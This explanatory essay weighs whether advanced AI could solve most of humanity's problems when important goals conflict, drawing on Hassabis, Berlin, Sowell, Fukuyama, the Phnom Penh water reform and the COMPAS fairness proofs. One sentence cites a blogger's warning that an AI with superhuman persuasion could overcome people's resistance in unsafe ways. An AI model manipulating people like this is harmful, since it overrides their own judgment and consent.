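# Could Advanced AI Solve Most of Humanity's Problems If Important Goals Conflict?

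## The claim, the objection and what counts as solving a problem

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) expect advanced AI to solve most of humanity's problems, from cancer to poverty and climate change. Critics answer that many of these problems are conflicts between things people want, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds the best human experts at most intellectual work and can run in many copies at once. Who is right depends partly on evidence, such as how past discoveries changed hunger and disease, and partly on what people mean by "most", "solve" and "conflict".

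### The claim

The best-known version of the claim comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chief executive of the AI company DeepMind, now part of Google. In a Stanford conversation presented by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled that DeepMind's business plan had two lines when it looked for investors in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." By solving intelligence he meant building artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. By "everything else" he meant "the big questions in science, all of them", followed closely by medicine. He now reads the second step more broadly and says he is sure that AI will help with climate, energy and disease.

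The argument that progress in science would help solve other problems rests on the idea that many problems depend on a few. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague, Hassabis describes knowledge as a tree in which a few "root node" problems support whole branches of research. His example is protein folding. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but working out a single shape in the laboratory used to take years. DeepMind's AlphaFold system learned from about 150,000 known structures and then predicted about 200 million more, which biologists now use as a starting point for work on drugs and diseases. Hassabis also counts fusion energy, weather, materials and mathematics as root node problems.

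If AI solves enough root-node problems, Hassabis expects "radical abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reports his forecast of a new golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with cures for major diseases and new materials for fusion or solar power. At Stanford he went further and spoke of a "non-zero sum world", in which one party's gain need no longer be another's loss. According to a report in Chinese, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), by October 2026 he expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years and said that he saw difficulties but nothing impossible in achieving the expected health benefits.

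The claim that AI could solve most problems is much narrower in its careful form than as a slogan. Hassabis forecasts a non-zero-sum world only "if we get the technology right". The question of whether AI could solve most problems assumes that this condition is met and AI does what people ask of it, setting aside the separate danger of AI that does something else. Hassabis told the Stanford audience that economic questions about who benefits come after the technology, followed by philosophical ones about meaning and purpose. Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's own institute, likewise holds that people must decide which transformations they want.

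### The objection

The objection has three steps:

1. Important goals conflict, so that getting more of one means accepting less of another.
2. Intelligence cannot remove a real conflict. It can find a good compromise, but a compromise still leaves somebody with less than they wanted.
3. Many of humanity's problems will therefore remain, however capable AI becomes.

Hassabis's own account of which problems suit AI gives the objection some support. He looks for three features: a huge space of possible answers, enough data (or a good enough simulator) to learn the structure of that space, and a clear objective to maximise or minimise. A game has a score, and a folding protein tends towards a state of low energy. A city that wants both cheap housing and open countryside has two objectives, and someone must decide how much of one is worth how much of the other before any system can search for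 the best plan. However, Hassabis was describing today's techniques, and a more capable system might not need such a clear objective. It might also find a way of building that spares the countryside. Much therefore depends on what "real" means in step two.

### Trade-offs and the frontier

Economists have a simple way of telling a real conflict from an apparent one. Suppose a clinic has 100 staff hours a week. Each week, 70 older patients want a check-up, which takes one hour, and 120 children need a vaccination, which takes half an hour. Serving them all would take 130 hours, 30 more than the clinic has.

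| Situation | Check-ups | Vaccinations |
|---|---|---|
| Poor scheduling wastes 20 of the 100 hours | 40 | 80 |
| Good scheduling, same staff | 50 | 100 |
| Good scheduling, every child vaccinated | 40 | 120 |
| New vaccine that takes a quarter of an hour to give | 70 | 120 |

A trade-off is a situation in which getting more of one goal means accepting less of another. The frontier is the set of available combinations in which neither goal can be improved without loss to the other. When the clinic is poorly scheduled, it is below its frontier, and a better timetable allows both ten more check-ups and twenty more vaccinations. This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The two groups of patients may have argued for years over who should get the clinic's time, even though a better timetable could have given both groups more of it.

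Once the timetable is good, the clinic is on the frontier, where it can vaccinate more children only by doing fewer check-ups. Vaccinating the last twenty children would mean ten fewer check-ups. A very capable planner can calculate this trade-off exactly and warn both groups how each choice would affect them, but the calculation doesn't determine which patients should wait.

The quicker vaccine moves the frontier, making new combinations possible. The clinic still has only 100 hours, and an hour spent on one group still can't be spent on the other, but everyone now gets what they came for. Step two of the objection holds when the frontier is fixed, but it can fail when new knowledge moves the frontier. Writers who trace most conflict to scarcity expect abundance to have the same effect on whole societies.

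Both groups in the example can be satisfied only because the patients' wants are limited. No child needs the same vaccination twice in a week. If each group had wanted to go first, or to have a larger share of the hours than the other, no vaccine would have satisfied both.

### What can stand in the way

Conflict is only one reason problems last. Five obstacles recur in medicine, farming, climate policy and other fields, and advanced AI affects each differently.

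- Missing knowledge: nobody yet has a method that works. Here AI has the most direct contribution to make.
- Slow physical work: someone has to run the trial, build the plant or deliver the dose. Such work is often the bottleneck, the slowest or scarcest step in a process, which limits the whole however fast the other steps become. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, counts it among the factors that limit what intelligence can do.
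- Lack of money or of willing parties: a method exists, but nobody pays for it, or the people who would have to act together do not.
- Conflict between goals: the parties could act, and every course open to them costs something that somebody values.
- Logical impossibility: an impossibility theorem proves that no method can satisfy a stated list of conditions together. People can give up one of the conditions, but greater intelligence does not get round the proof.

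Hassabis suspects there is also a softer limit, similar to the last of these: some problems have solutions that no ordinary computer could find in a practical amount of time. He adds that AlphaFold found useful answers in a space far too large to search exhaustively, because a good approximation was enough.

The third obstacle is easy to underrate. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) reviews progress on the goals that UN members set in 2015 for 2030. It puts the annual funding shortfall at $4 trillion, records a 23 per cent fall in official aid in 2025, and concludes that "the task is not to discover the path" but to find the collective will to take it. If that is right, an AI that finds ways to meet the goals addresses the smaller part of the difficulty, unless those ways are so cheap that they need much less will.

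Hassabis's own industry is another example. He calls the race between AI companies a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting although all would do better by cooperating. Every leading laboratory wants to avoid a catastrophe, he says, but a company that takes longer over safety loses ground to one that does not. In the terms of the clinic example, the companies are stuck below the frontier, because they can see a Pareto improvement that none of them can reach alone.

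Unwillingness and conflict are hard to tell apart in practice, since a finance ministry that declines to fund a vaccine usually has another use for the money. One rough test is whether the refusal would disappear if the cost fell sharply. If it would, research could help by lowering the cost.

### "Most" and "solve"

Whether AI could solve *most* problems depends on whether one counts problems or weighs them by the harm they do. A count depends on an arbitrary choice of list, since "disease" can be one entry or ten thousand. Weighing by harm avoids this but can give a very different answer. If disease caused half of all the harm on a list of twenty problems, curing it would remove one problem in twenty but half of the harm. Proponents who begin with medicine therefore have a stronger case when problems are weighed by harm, while critics who point to the number of human quarrels are counting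 problems.

"Solve" is also ambiguous. It may mean to end a problem, to reduce it greatly, or to make it cheap to manage. The United Nations reports that 134 countries have met the target for reducing child mortality. This is a success in the second sense, because children in those countries still die. If solving a problem means ending it, the objection holds almost automatically, because hardly any problem ends completely. Under the looser definitions, a critic has to show that conflicts between goals prevent even large reductions.

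The choice of standard can change a published figure by more than half. The United Nations finds that, of its 139 targets with trend data, 36 per cent are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent are moving too slowly and 15 per cent are worse off than in 2015. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a UN research network, counts only the targets it expects the world to reach by 2030, and puts the share at 16 per cent in its *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026).

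The two conclusions are also compatible as stated, because AI could solve most of humanity's problems and still leave many unsolved. To disagree in substance, the critic must claim that the unsolved problems would make up a large share of the total, by number or by harm.

### An attempt at a count

An early attempt to quantify what AI could do used the same UN goals. In *The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals*, Vinuesa, Azizpour and colleagues (2020) checked whether published evidence showed AI helping or hindering each of the 169 targets under the 17 goals. The ten authors, from engineering and the natural and social sciences, made the expert judgments themselves. They divided up the goals, searched the literature, gave each result to a colleague who had not worked on it to review, and discussed the results until they agreed.

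"The role of artificial intelligence in achieving the Sustainable Development Goals" reports evidence that AI could help achieve 134 of the goals' 169 targets (79 per cent) and hinder 59 (35 per cent), so at least 24 targets appear on both lists. One of these is the target of ending extreme poverty. AI can locate poor areas from satellite images, but it can also raise the qualifications that jobs demand, which shuts poorer people out.

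The team counted a link if a single published study supported it. When they weighted the links by the quality of the evidence, from 1 for strong and general data down to 0.25 for speculation, the shares fell to 71 per cent for help and 23 per cent for hindrance. They warned that researchers and companies have an interest in publishing good news, and that harms may take longer to appear.

The 79 per cent figure does not answer the whole question, because helping with a target is much less than reaching it. The study also counted as AI any software that could, for example, recognise images or make predictions, so we can learn little from it about systems that outperform the best human experts.

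Later studies have mostly addressed a different question. *The Impact of AI in Sustainable Development Goal Implementation* (2024) polled experts in two rounds and found a mean score of 78.8 per cent for AI's effect on the goals. The score rates how positive the effect is, not the share of targets affected. The experts were neutral on only two goals, both of which depend heavily on agreement between parties: peace and strong institutions, and international partnership.

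*The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 69 countries between 2000 and 2023, adjusting for national differences such as income and education. The spread of AI was associated with better access to clean energy and better industrial infrastructure, but the study found no robust progress on responsible consumption or climate action. These data cannot fully separate the effect of AI from other differences between countries, and they end before the most capable systems arrived. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if AI had mainly brought countries closer to their existing frontiers.

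None of these studies counts conflicts between the goals themselves. The closest is *Exploring the interplay between Planetary Boundaries and Sustainable Development Goals* (Rhomrasi, Manchón and colleagues, 2025), whose team includes two members of the 2020 group. They used a language model to search 40,037 climate articles for links between the UN goals and nine environmental limits, such as those on land use and ocean acidity. The model first labelled 44.9 per cent of the links as trade-offs. A second model then checked whether progress on one side actually damaged the other, and the share fell to 21.1 per cent.

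Many of the rejected cases were pairs that decline together from a shared cause. Three-quarters of the links between marine life and ocean acidity looked like trade-offs, but in nearly all of those, carbon dioxide emissions were harming both. Other conflicts looked harder to resolve. The first pass marked 78.1 per cent of the links between ending hunger and protecting land as trade-offs, and the team attributes the pressure to expanding farmland. These figures are shares of statements in a literature, sorted by a model that is now old, and they do not measure how much harm each conflict does. They do suggest that a critic who counts every apparent trade-off as real will overcount, perhaps by a factor of two.

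An AI application that benefits society as a whole may not benefit each person in it. Vinuesa and colleagues argued that AI should not resolve this kind of conflict, because everyone with a stake in it must take part in finding a solution.

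## The argument that important goals conflict at any level of intelligence

Some conflicts may be impossible for any human or machine to resolve, because the goods at stake cannot exist together. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin made the best-known case for this view, long before capable AI existed.

### Goods that cannot coexist

*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1969) begins by arguing that once people agree on ends, the only questions left are about means, which are technical and "capable of being settled by experts or machines", whereas disagreements about ends are political. Anyone who expects a single great event, such as the final triumph of reason, to end politics must therefore believe that every moral and political problem can become a technical one. Berlin had Marxists in mind, among others. Hassabis's plan to solve intelligence and then everything else is somewhat similar, although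 he leaves meaning and purpose for later.

In a later address, printed in The New York Review of Books in 1988, Berlin denied that the true answers to all genuine questions fit together. He said most Western thinkers since Plato had assumed that they do, and also that every genuine question has one true answer and that some reliable method leads to it. Greater intelligence would improve the method, but if Berlin is right, it would not make the answers fit together.

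Berlin began to doubt that all important goals are compatible when he read Machiavelli, who thought that a strong republic needs citizens with the Roman virtues, who are bold and willing to seize and use power. Machiavelli thought citizens who practised Christian humility would be no match for ruthless rivals. He held that nobody could combine the two sets of virtues, and he left his readers to choose between them without calling the Christian ones false. Berlin came to see similar conflicts between liberty and equality ("total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs"), justice and mercy, and spontaneity and planning.

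Berlin calls a world in which all good things coexist incoherent, not just hard to reach. That we cannot have everything is, in his words, "a necessary, not a contingent, truth". Complete freedom for the powerful includes the freedom to dominate the weak, and the weak are secure only if the powerful lack that freedom. If somebody describes a perfect world with both complete freedom and complete security, Berlin replies that this person no longer means by "freedom" or "security" what we mean. No discovery can remove the conflict, because it comes from the goods themselves and not from our ignorance of how to get them.

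The philosopher Bernard Williams stated the claim more exactly in *Conflicts of values* (online edition 2012), writing that we cannot conceive of all conflict between values ending without some value being lost. His claim allows that conflict could end, for example if people stopped caring about mercy or a government trained everyone to want the same things, but something good would be lost.

Berlin's argument is strongest for goods taken to the limit, such as total liberty, and he is moderate about anything short of that. He says people can soften collisions between values by balancing claims, lists hunger and misery among the ills people can cure, and warns against dramatising the incompatibility of values. He thinks the first public duty is to prevent extreme suffering. His argument gives no reason to expect that an AI would fail to end hunger and most disease, and it would still hold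 if one succeeded.

Berlin also argues, more practically, that every solution creates a new situation with its own needs, so children forget the troubles their grandparents escaped and face new ones. This may well be true, and the list of problems would then never get shorter, but the total harm could still fall. A country that once worried about dying infants and now worries about loneliness in old age has a new problem but is much better off.

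### Solutions and trade-offs

The American economist Thomas Sowell reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. In a 1985 column quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he mocked the "morally anointed" for thinking that trade-offs are not good enough and that "there must be solutions". A solution, in Sowell's sense, leaves no further trade-off to make, regardless of the resources needed to find it. In the clinic example, the quicker vaccine would count as a solution, unlike the better timetable.

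Sowell later sorted political thinkers by two "visions" of human nature, which the economist Bryan Caplan summarises in a critical essay, *Thomas Sowell's A Conflict of Visions*. In the constrained vision, human reason is weak and selfishness is permanent, so societies must rely on incentives and inherited customs. In the unconstrained vision, reason can be powerful and people can become much better, so institutions that we could change are to blame for war and poverty. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books traced the constrained vision to economists' idea of a competitive market, where incentives lead many separate people to wiser decisions than any of them could reach by reasoning alone.

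Sowell's trade-offs therefore depend on what people are like, while Berlin's follow from the values themselves, so Sowell's argument is more vulnerable to advanced AI. If human reason is weak because no one mind can take in enough information, an AI system that runs in many copies might do better. But better reasoning would not by itself end scarcity or make the system's users less selfish.

Caplan also doubts that the two visions describe real thinkers. Sowell counts the philosopher Thomas Hobbes as constrained, yet Hobbes wanted a single sovereign to decide for everybody on explicitly rational grounds, which is an unconstrained position by Sowell's own definition. This criticism doesn't undermine the contrast between solutions and trade-offs, but the contrast gives no way to tell which of today's problems can be solved and which allow only trade-offs.

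### Choices where neither option is better

A trade-off is easier to settle when people can measure both sides in the same unit. Berlin thought that many values share no scale for weighing a gain in one against a loss in another, and he compared the belief that they do to the idea that a slide rule could make moral decisions. Philosophers call values without a shared scale incommensurable.

Conflicting goals can lead to what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls a hard choice, in which neither option is better than the other, yet the two are not equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies a simple test for this to a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his mother. The student thought neither option was better. If they had been equal, any small improvement to one would have made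 it the better choice. But if he had learned that he would be slightly more useful as a soldier than he had thought, he would still have been torn, so the two options were not equal.

More knowledge would not have helped the student either. Even if he had foreseen exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, the choice would have been just as hard. Some philosophers disagree, holding that one option in a hard choice is always better and that we just do not know which. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent adviser could have told the student what to do. Wang calls this a minority position and rejects it without arguing against it, but the objection loses much of its force against advanced AI if that position is right.

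Some choices between incommensurable values are easy. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, where nobody hesitates even though no common unit measures the two.

The legal scholar Allan McCay applies the idea to AI in a summary of his 2025 article on AI's "apples and oranges" problem. He argues that AI may automate less legal work than people expect, because lawyers often have to weigh things as different as justice and efficiency. He suggests that a system that excelled at other tasks but could not rationally resolve such conflicts would have only "superishintelligence" and would be harder to align with human values. He proposes a kind of Turing test to find out how well AI models cope with these conflicts. The difficulty with his argument is that reason may favour neither option. In that case, a machine that finds no reason to prefer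 one has made no mistake, and a wise human would do no better.

Wang's argument about machines is more exact. An AI agent with several objectives usually either gives each one a weight and adds up the scores, or lists every option on the frontier. That list mixes hard choices with ties and with easy cases like the Holocaust and the cake.

Weighting values cannot identify a hard choice, because it can only produce a winner or a tie. Suppose option A scores 8 on one value and 4 on another, while option B scores 4 and 8. An agent that weights the values equally gives both options an average of 6 and treats them as tied. If A's first score rises to 8.5, the agent picks A.

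Wang suggests a possible fix in which the agent runs several scorers, each with different but reasonable weights, and calls a choice hard when they rank the options differently. With weights of 60:40, A wins by 6.4 to 5.6. With weights of 40:60, B wins by the same margin. The rankings still differ after the small improvement to A, just as Sartre's student would still have been torn.

Recognising a hard choice does not settle it. Wang agrees with Chang that people can sometimes settle a hard choice by deliberating until they prefer one option, without learning anything new. To do the same, an AI agent would have to change its own objectives, and Wang is unsure whether people should allow that.

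These arguments apply best to systems that explicitly optimise, such as the route planner in a self-driving car. Wang treats language models separately, because they predict text and do not weigh real options, and says only that no study has shown that they can identify hard choices. The most capable AI agents are now built on language models, so these arguments apply less well to advanced AI than they first appear to. The objection does not depend on them, however, because even an AI that recognised every hard choice could not have both sent the student to war and kept him at home.

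### When intelligence is not what is missing

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a separate argument that does not depend on a clash between ultimate values. He thinks that for an economy to grow, people have to build things in the physical world, where designs fail and need revising, and overcome other people's objections. In his view, these difficulties hold back growth, rather than a shortage of intelligence.

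Fukuyama's example comes from a talk by an engineer at a leading AI company, who suggested that AI would soon be able to bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good city water system looks like. Residents do not want to pay more for water, and unionised workers fear that automation will cost them their jobs. Business owners do not want the streets dug up, and the finance minister has other priorities. In many cities, armed "water mafias" buy water cheaply, resell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who interferes. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, he writes, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

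Much of this conflict is between parties. The resident who wants cheap water and the worker who wants a secure job may hold the same values but want different outcomes. Such conflicts can be as hard to resolve as those Berlin described, but a change in circumstances can end them, as happened in at least one city.

### A test in Phnom Penh

In 1993 the water utility of Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, faced nearly every obstacle on Fukuyama's list. Biswas and Tortajada (2009), in *Water Supply of Phnom Penh*, reconstruct what happened from the utility's data and from interviews with staff, customers and donors. The utility earned nothing from 72 per cent of the water it produced. Some leaked away, and some went to people who did not pay, including ministers and the army. Staff sold illegal connections to the main pipe for $5,000 each and stole water-treatment chemicals. One survey found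 13,901 households that received water but no bills, and thousands more that paid bills but received no water.

By 2008 the unpaid share had fallen to 6.2 per cent. The World Bank's *Cambodia* (2009) records that daily production capacity rose from 65,000 cubic metres in 1993 to 235,000 in 2006, while staff per thousand connections fell from 22 to 4. *Water Supply of Phnom Penh* (2010) reports that the number of customers grew by 662 per cent between 1993 and 2008. Because it had more than seven times as many customers, the utility could cut staff per connection this far without dismissing most of its workers.

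None of the techniques was new. The utility installed meters, replaced old pipes, sent out repair teams day and night and closed 1,945 underground tanks from which residents had been drawing water without a meter. The larger change was in how it managed people. Ek Sonn Chan, who became director in 1993, made employees pay for their own water and dismissed a well-connected man for corruption. If a meter reader missed an illegal connection and a colleague found it, the utility rewarded the colleague and penalized the meter reader. Salaries rose more than tenfold between 1994 and 2004. A 1996 government decree let the utility run itself as a business and hire and fire its own staff.

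Some of the resistance was violent. Ek told McPherson (*On tap*, 2013) that a three-star general had refused to have a meter. When Ek went to cut off the supply himself, the general put a gun to his head. Ek later had the pipe disconnected from a distance, and the general came to Ek's office to negotiate. Ek pointed out that the water bill was less than the pay of one of the general's thirty bodyguards, and the general gave in.

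The utility also had to raise its prices. The Asian Development Bank surveyed households in 1996 before proposing new tariffs, and the results show who stood to gain or lose. Prices are in Cambodian riels, then about 2,500 to the dollar.

| Source of water before the reform | Share of households | Old price per cubic metre | Proposed price | Old share of income | New share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
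| Own piped connection | 42% | 280 | 575 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Bought from a neighbour | 16% | 2,652 | 400 | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Vendors, rivers and wells | 42% | 2,124 | 450 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Households that already had a connection would pay about twice as much, and everyone else would pay far less. Total savings would be about four times the total extra cost. The neighbours and vendors who had sold water would lose income, so the reform was not a Pareto improvement, but the people it helped most included the poorest. According to a radio report published by LAist, a 60-year-old woman who had paid a dollar a day for dirty water from a truck later paid about $4 a month for a tap in her home. A resident on the outskirts told the World Bank (2010) that she expected piped water to cost a quarter of what she had paid a private seller.

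The case supports Fukuyama's view of what was missing. Biswas and Tortajada conclude that the knowledge and technology had been available for years and that cities lacked "dynamic leadership and political will". However, the utility itself lacked much of that knowledge. In 1992 it had five engineers and three technicians able to connect a meter, and the maps of its pipes had disappeared under the Khmer Rouge, the regime that had emptied the city in the 1970s. A Japanese team spent ten months writing the plan that later projects followed. An AI system could presumably have done much of that work faster, but it could not have confronted the general.

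Phnom Penh is also evidence that intelligence can help overcome resistance. The bank's survey showed that residents would accept a higher price if the service improved first, so the utility improved the service before raising the price. This analysis turned a likely fight into a bargain, and AI might find more such bargains. But the blogger falkai warns in *The hard problems for superintelligence* that an AI with superhuman persuasion could overcome people's resistance in deeply unsafe ways.

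How far other cities could follow is uncertain. *Deciphering Capacity Development through the Lenses of "Pockets of Effectiveness"* (Kuwajima, 2016) treats the utility as an exception in its surroundings, and Biswas and Tortajada found that no other public body in Cambodia came close to it. The reform also had help that an ordinary city lacks. A civil war and a trade embargo had just ended, the economy was growing by more than 8 per cent a year, and Japan alone gave grants of $25 million in 1995 and $21 million in 1997. The result also takes continued work to maintain. Khen, Samaun and Long (2025), who work for the utility, report in *Building a Resilient Water Future for Phnom Penh, Cambodia* that the unpaid share was 8.93 per cent in 2023 and that ageing pipes make leaks harder to control.

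### What the objection still needs

Berlin, Chang and Fukuyama give good reasons to believe that some important goals conflict. To conclude from this that most problems will remain, a critic must also argue that people already do about as well as present knowledge allows, that new knowledge will not change what is possible, and that the sacrifices involved are large.

An optimist can answer that people often do far worse than present knowledge allows. Phnom Penh in 1993 was far from its frontier, and nobody had to give up anything of value to stop the leaks. A sceptic may reply that conflict kept the city there, since the people who profited from the old system defended it. This is a fair point about politics, but it changes the meaning of "frontier". If the frontier includes only what every powerful party will accept, almost any bad arrangement is on it by definition, and the claim that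 we can't improve on it becomes empty.

New knowledge can also move the frontier, as the quicker vaccine did for the clinic. The sceptic can reply that some limits are matters of logic and cannot move, such as Berlin's example of total liberty or the proof that certain fairness rules for risk scores cannot all hold at once. Other limits may be physical. Fukuyama argues that the planet cannot support eight billion people at an American standard of living, and that growth of 10 per cent a year would soon exhaust its land, water and energy. At that rate an economy would be about 17 times as large after 30 years. However, his conclusion assumes that each extra dollar of output will keep using nearly as much of these resources as the last, and research can change that.

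The size of a sacrifice matters as much as whether it is necessary. Connected households in Phnom Penh had to give up less than one per cent of their income. Berlin himself recommends a compromise between liberty and equality, which most societies already live with. The sceptic can answer that a loss that is small on average may ruin a particular water seller, and that without a common unit nobody can prove that a loss of liberty is small. Both points are true, but the examples of the Holocaust and the cake show that people can often tell a large loss from a small one without a common unit.

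The sceptic's best remaining argument is that somebody has to choose a point on the frontier, and that this choice is a value judgement. Wang gives the example of donated livers in the United States. If a liver can travel further, very sick patients have a fairer chance wherever they live, but the organ spends longer without blood and transport costs more. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of possible policies on historical data. One ranked patients by medical urgency and subtracted a fixed penalty for distance. The simulations showed which policies were worse than another on every measure, which policymakers could then discard. The researchers left policymakers to decide how many extra deaths a fairer spread between regions is worth, since the simulations did not show this.

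As with the clinic's hours, better calculation would not produce an answer. Pooling people's opinions does not always produce one either. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions, and in what planners call "wicked" problems, the parties disagree about what the problem is. The optimist can accept all of this. If two policies present a hard choice, neither is better, and a committee that picks either one has not failed its patients. A much larger supply of livers, from donors or a laboratory, could save lives under every policy on the frontier, although the committee would still have to choose among those policies.

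## Criminal risk scores: a conflict between fair rules proved by arithmetic

Unlike simulations such as those for donated livers, a mathematical proof can rule out a better policy that nobody has thought to test. One such proof, about the scores American courts use to predict crime, came out of a public dispute in which both sides had their facts right.

### The COMPAS dispute

In Broward County, Florida, most people answer a questionnaire when they enter jail. COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe, turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that the person will commit another crime. The county uses the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) called the software biased against Black people.

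The evidence comes from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which matched two years of scores to court records. The reporters counted defendants as reoffending if they had a new arrest within two years, and as higher risk if they scored 5 or more.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, lower risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
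| Reoffended, lower risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled 45 per cent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. These percentages are the false positive rates. The false negative rate, the share of people who did reoffend whom COMPAS had labelled lower risk, was higher for white defendants (48 per cent) than for Black defendants (28 per cent).

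Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of bias. The company compared reoffending rates among defendants with the same label. Of those labelled higher-risk, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so the label meant nearly the same for both groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, defends COMPAS on the related ground that each score corresponds to about the same risk whatever the defendant's race, a property called calibration.

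Both sides were right because they divided the same 805 people by different totals. ProPublica divided by the number of Black defendants who did not reoffend, and Northpointe by the number labelled higher risk. The two rates are easy to confuse. Even ProPublica wrote, in its reply to Northpointe, that 45 per cent of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified. The correct figure for that group is 37 per cent, lower than the 41 per cent for higher-risk white defendants.

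The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and still be biased from the defendant's. A judge wants to know how likely people with a given label are to reoffend, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of being wrongly labeled high risk.

### Why no score can satisfy both

Northpointe had said that the difference in errors was a natural result of applying an unbiased score to groups with different distributions of scores. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed exactly how this happens, using four quantities for each group:

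- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of people with a higher-risk label who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of reoffenders with a lower-risk label.
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk label.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong flags is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

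FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, p/(1 − p) differs between them, and so must their false positive rates, unless the score never flags anybody wrongly. In Broward County the base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so p/(1 − p) was 1.06 and 0.65. Even with equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

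A court can choose which kind of equality to give up. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates without changing what the label means would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28 to about 70 per cent, a large loss of accuracy. Using a different cut-off for each group loses less accuracy but changes what the label means. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which two groups have base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. Lowering the second group's cut-off to a risk of 30 per cent raises its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent, the same as the first group's. Some people in the second group then get a higher-risk label, while people in the first group with the same risk get a lower-risk one.

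A cleverer score cannot escape the conflict either. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered scores that state a probability and asked for three things:

1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
2. Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
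3. Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If non-reoffenders score x on average and reoffenders score y, then p = py + (1 − p)x. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. The equation can then hold for two different values of p only if x is 0 and y is 1, meaning the score is always right. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

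In their proof, Kleinberg and his colleagues already assume a highly intelligent predictor, one that knows the exact risk for every combination of recorded facts. Even this predictor cannot satisfy all the fairness rules at once unless those facts determine who will reoffend. The result also applies to a judge who uses no software, and it predates the dispute over COMPAS. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace it to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers found that several definitions of a fair school or employment test could not all be met together.

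### What better prediction can do

An AI system could still shrink the conflict by predicting better. For example, two groups of 3,000 people might have reoffending rates of 50 and 20 per cent. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people flagged by an ordinary score reoffend, and the score misses 30 per cent of those who reoffend. With an excellent score, those figures are 95 and 5 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
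|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 1,500 | 600 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| Ordinary score: correct flags | 1,050 | 420 |
| Ordinary score: wrong flags | 700 | 280 |
| Ordinary score: false positive rate | 47% | 12% |
| Excellent score: correct flags | 1,425 | 570 |
| Excellent score: wrong flags | 75 | 30 |
| Excellent score: false positive rate | 5% | 1.3% |

With the excellent score, 875 fewer people get a wrong label, and the gap between the groups falls from 35 percentage points to less than four. However, a non-reoffender in group A is still four times as likely as one in group B to get the wrong label. The conflict therefore looks nearly solved when measured by the number of people harmed, but no better when measured by the ratio between the two groups' chances.

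Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, turn this into a general rule for scores that are calibrated over the whole population. They add up the differences between groups in how often people with the same score reoffend and in the average scores of people with the same outcome, giving more weight to common cases where both groups are well represented. The total, which they call the "unfairness budget", equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how much the groups' outcomes differ, so halving the error halves the budget. In the example, the multiplier is 0.33, the difference between group A's share of reoffenders (71 per cent) and its share of everyone else (38 per cent).

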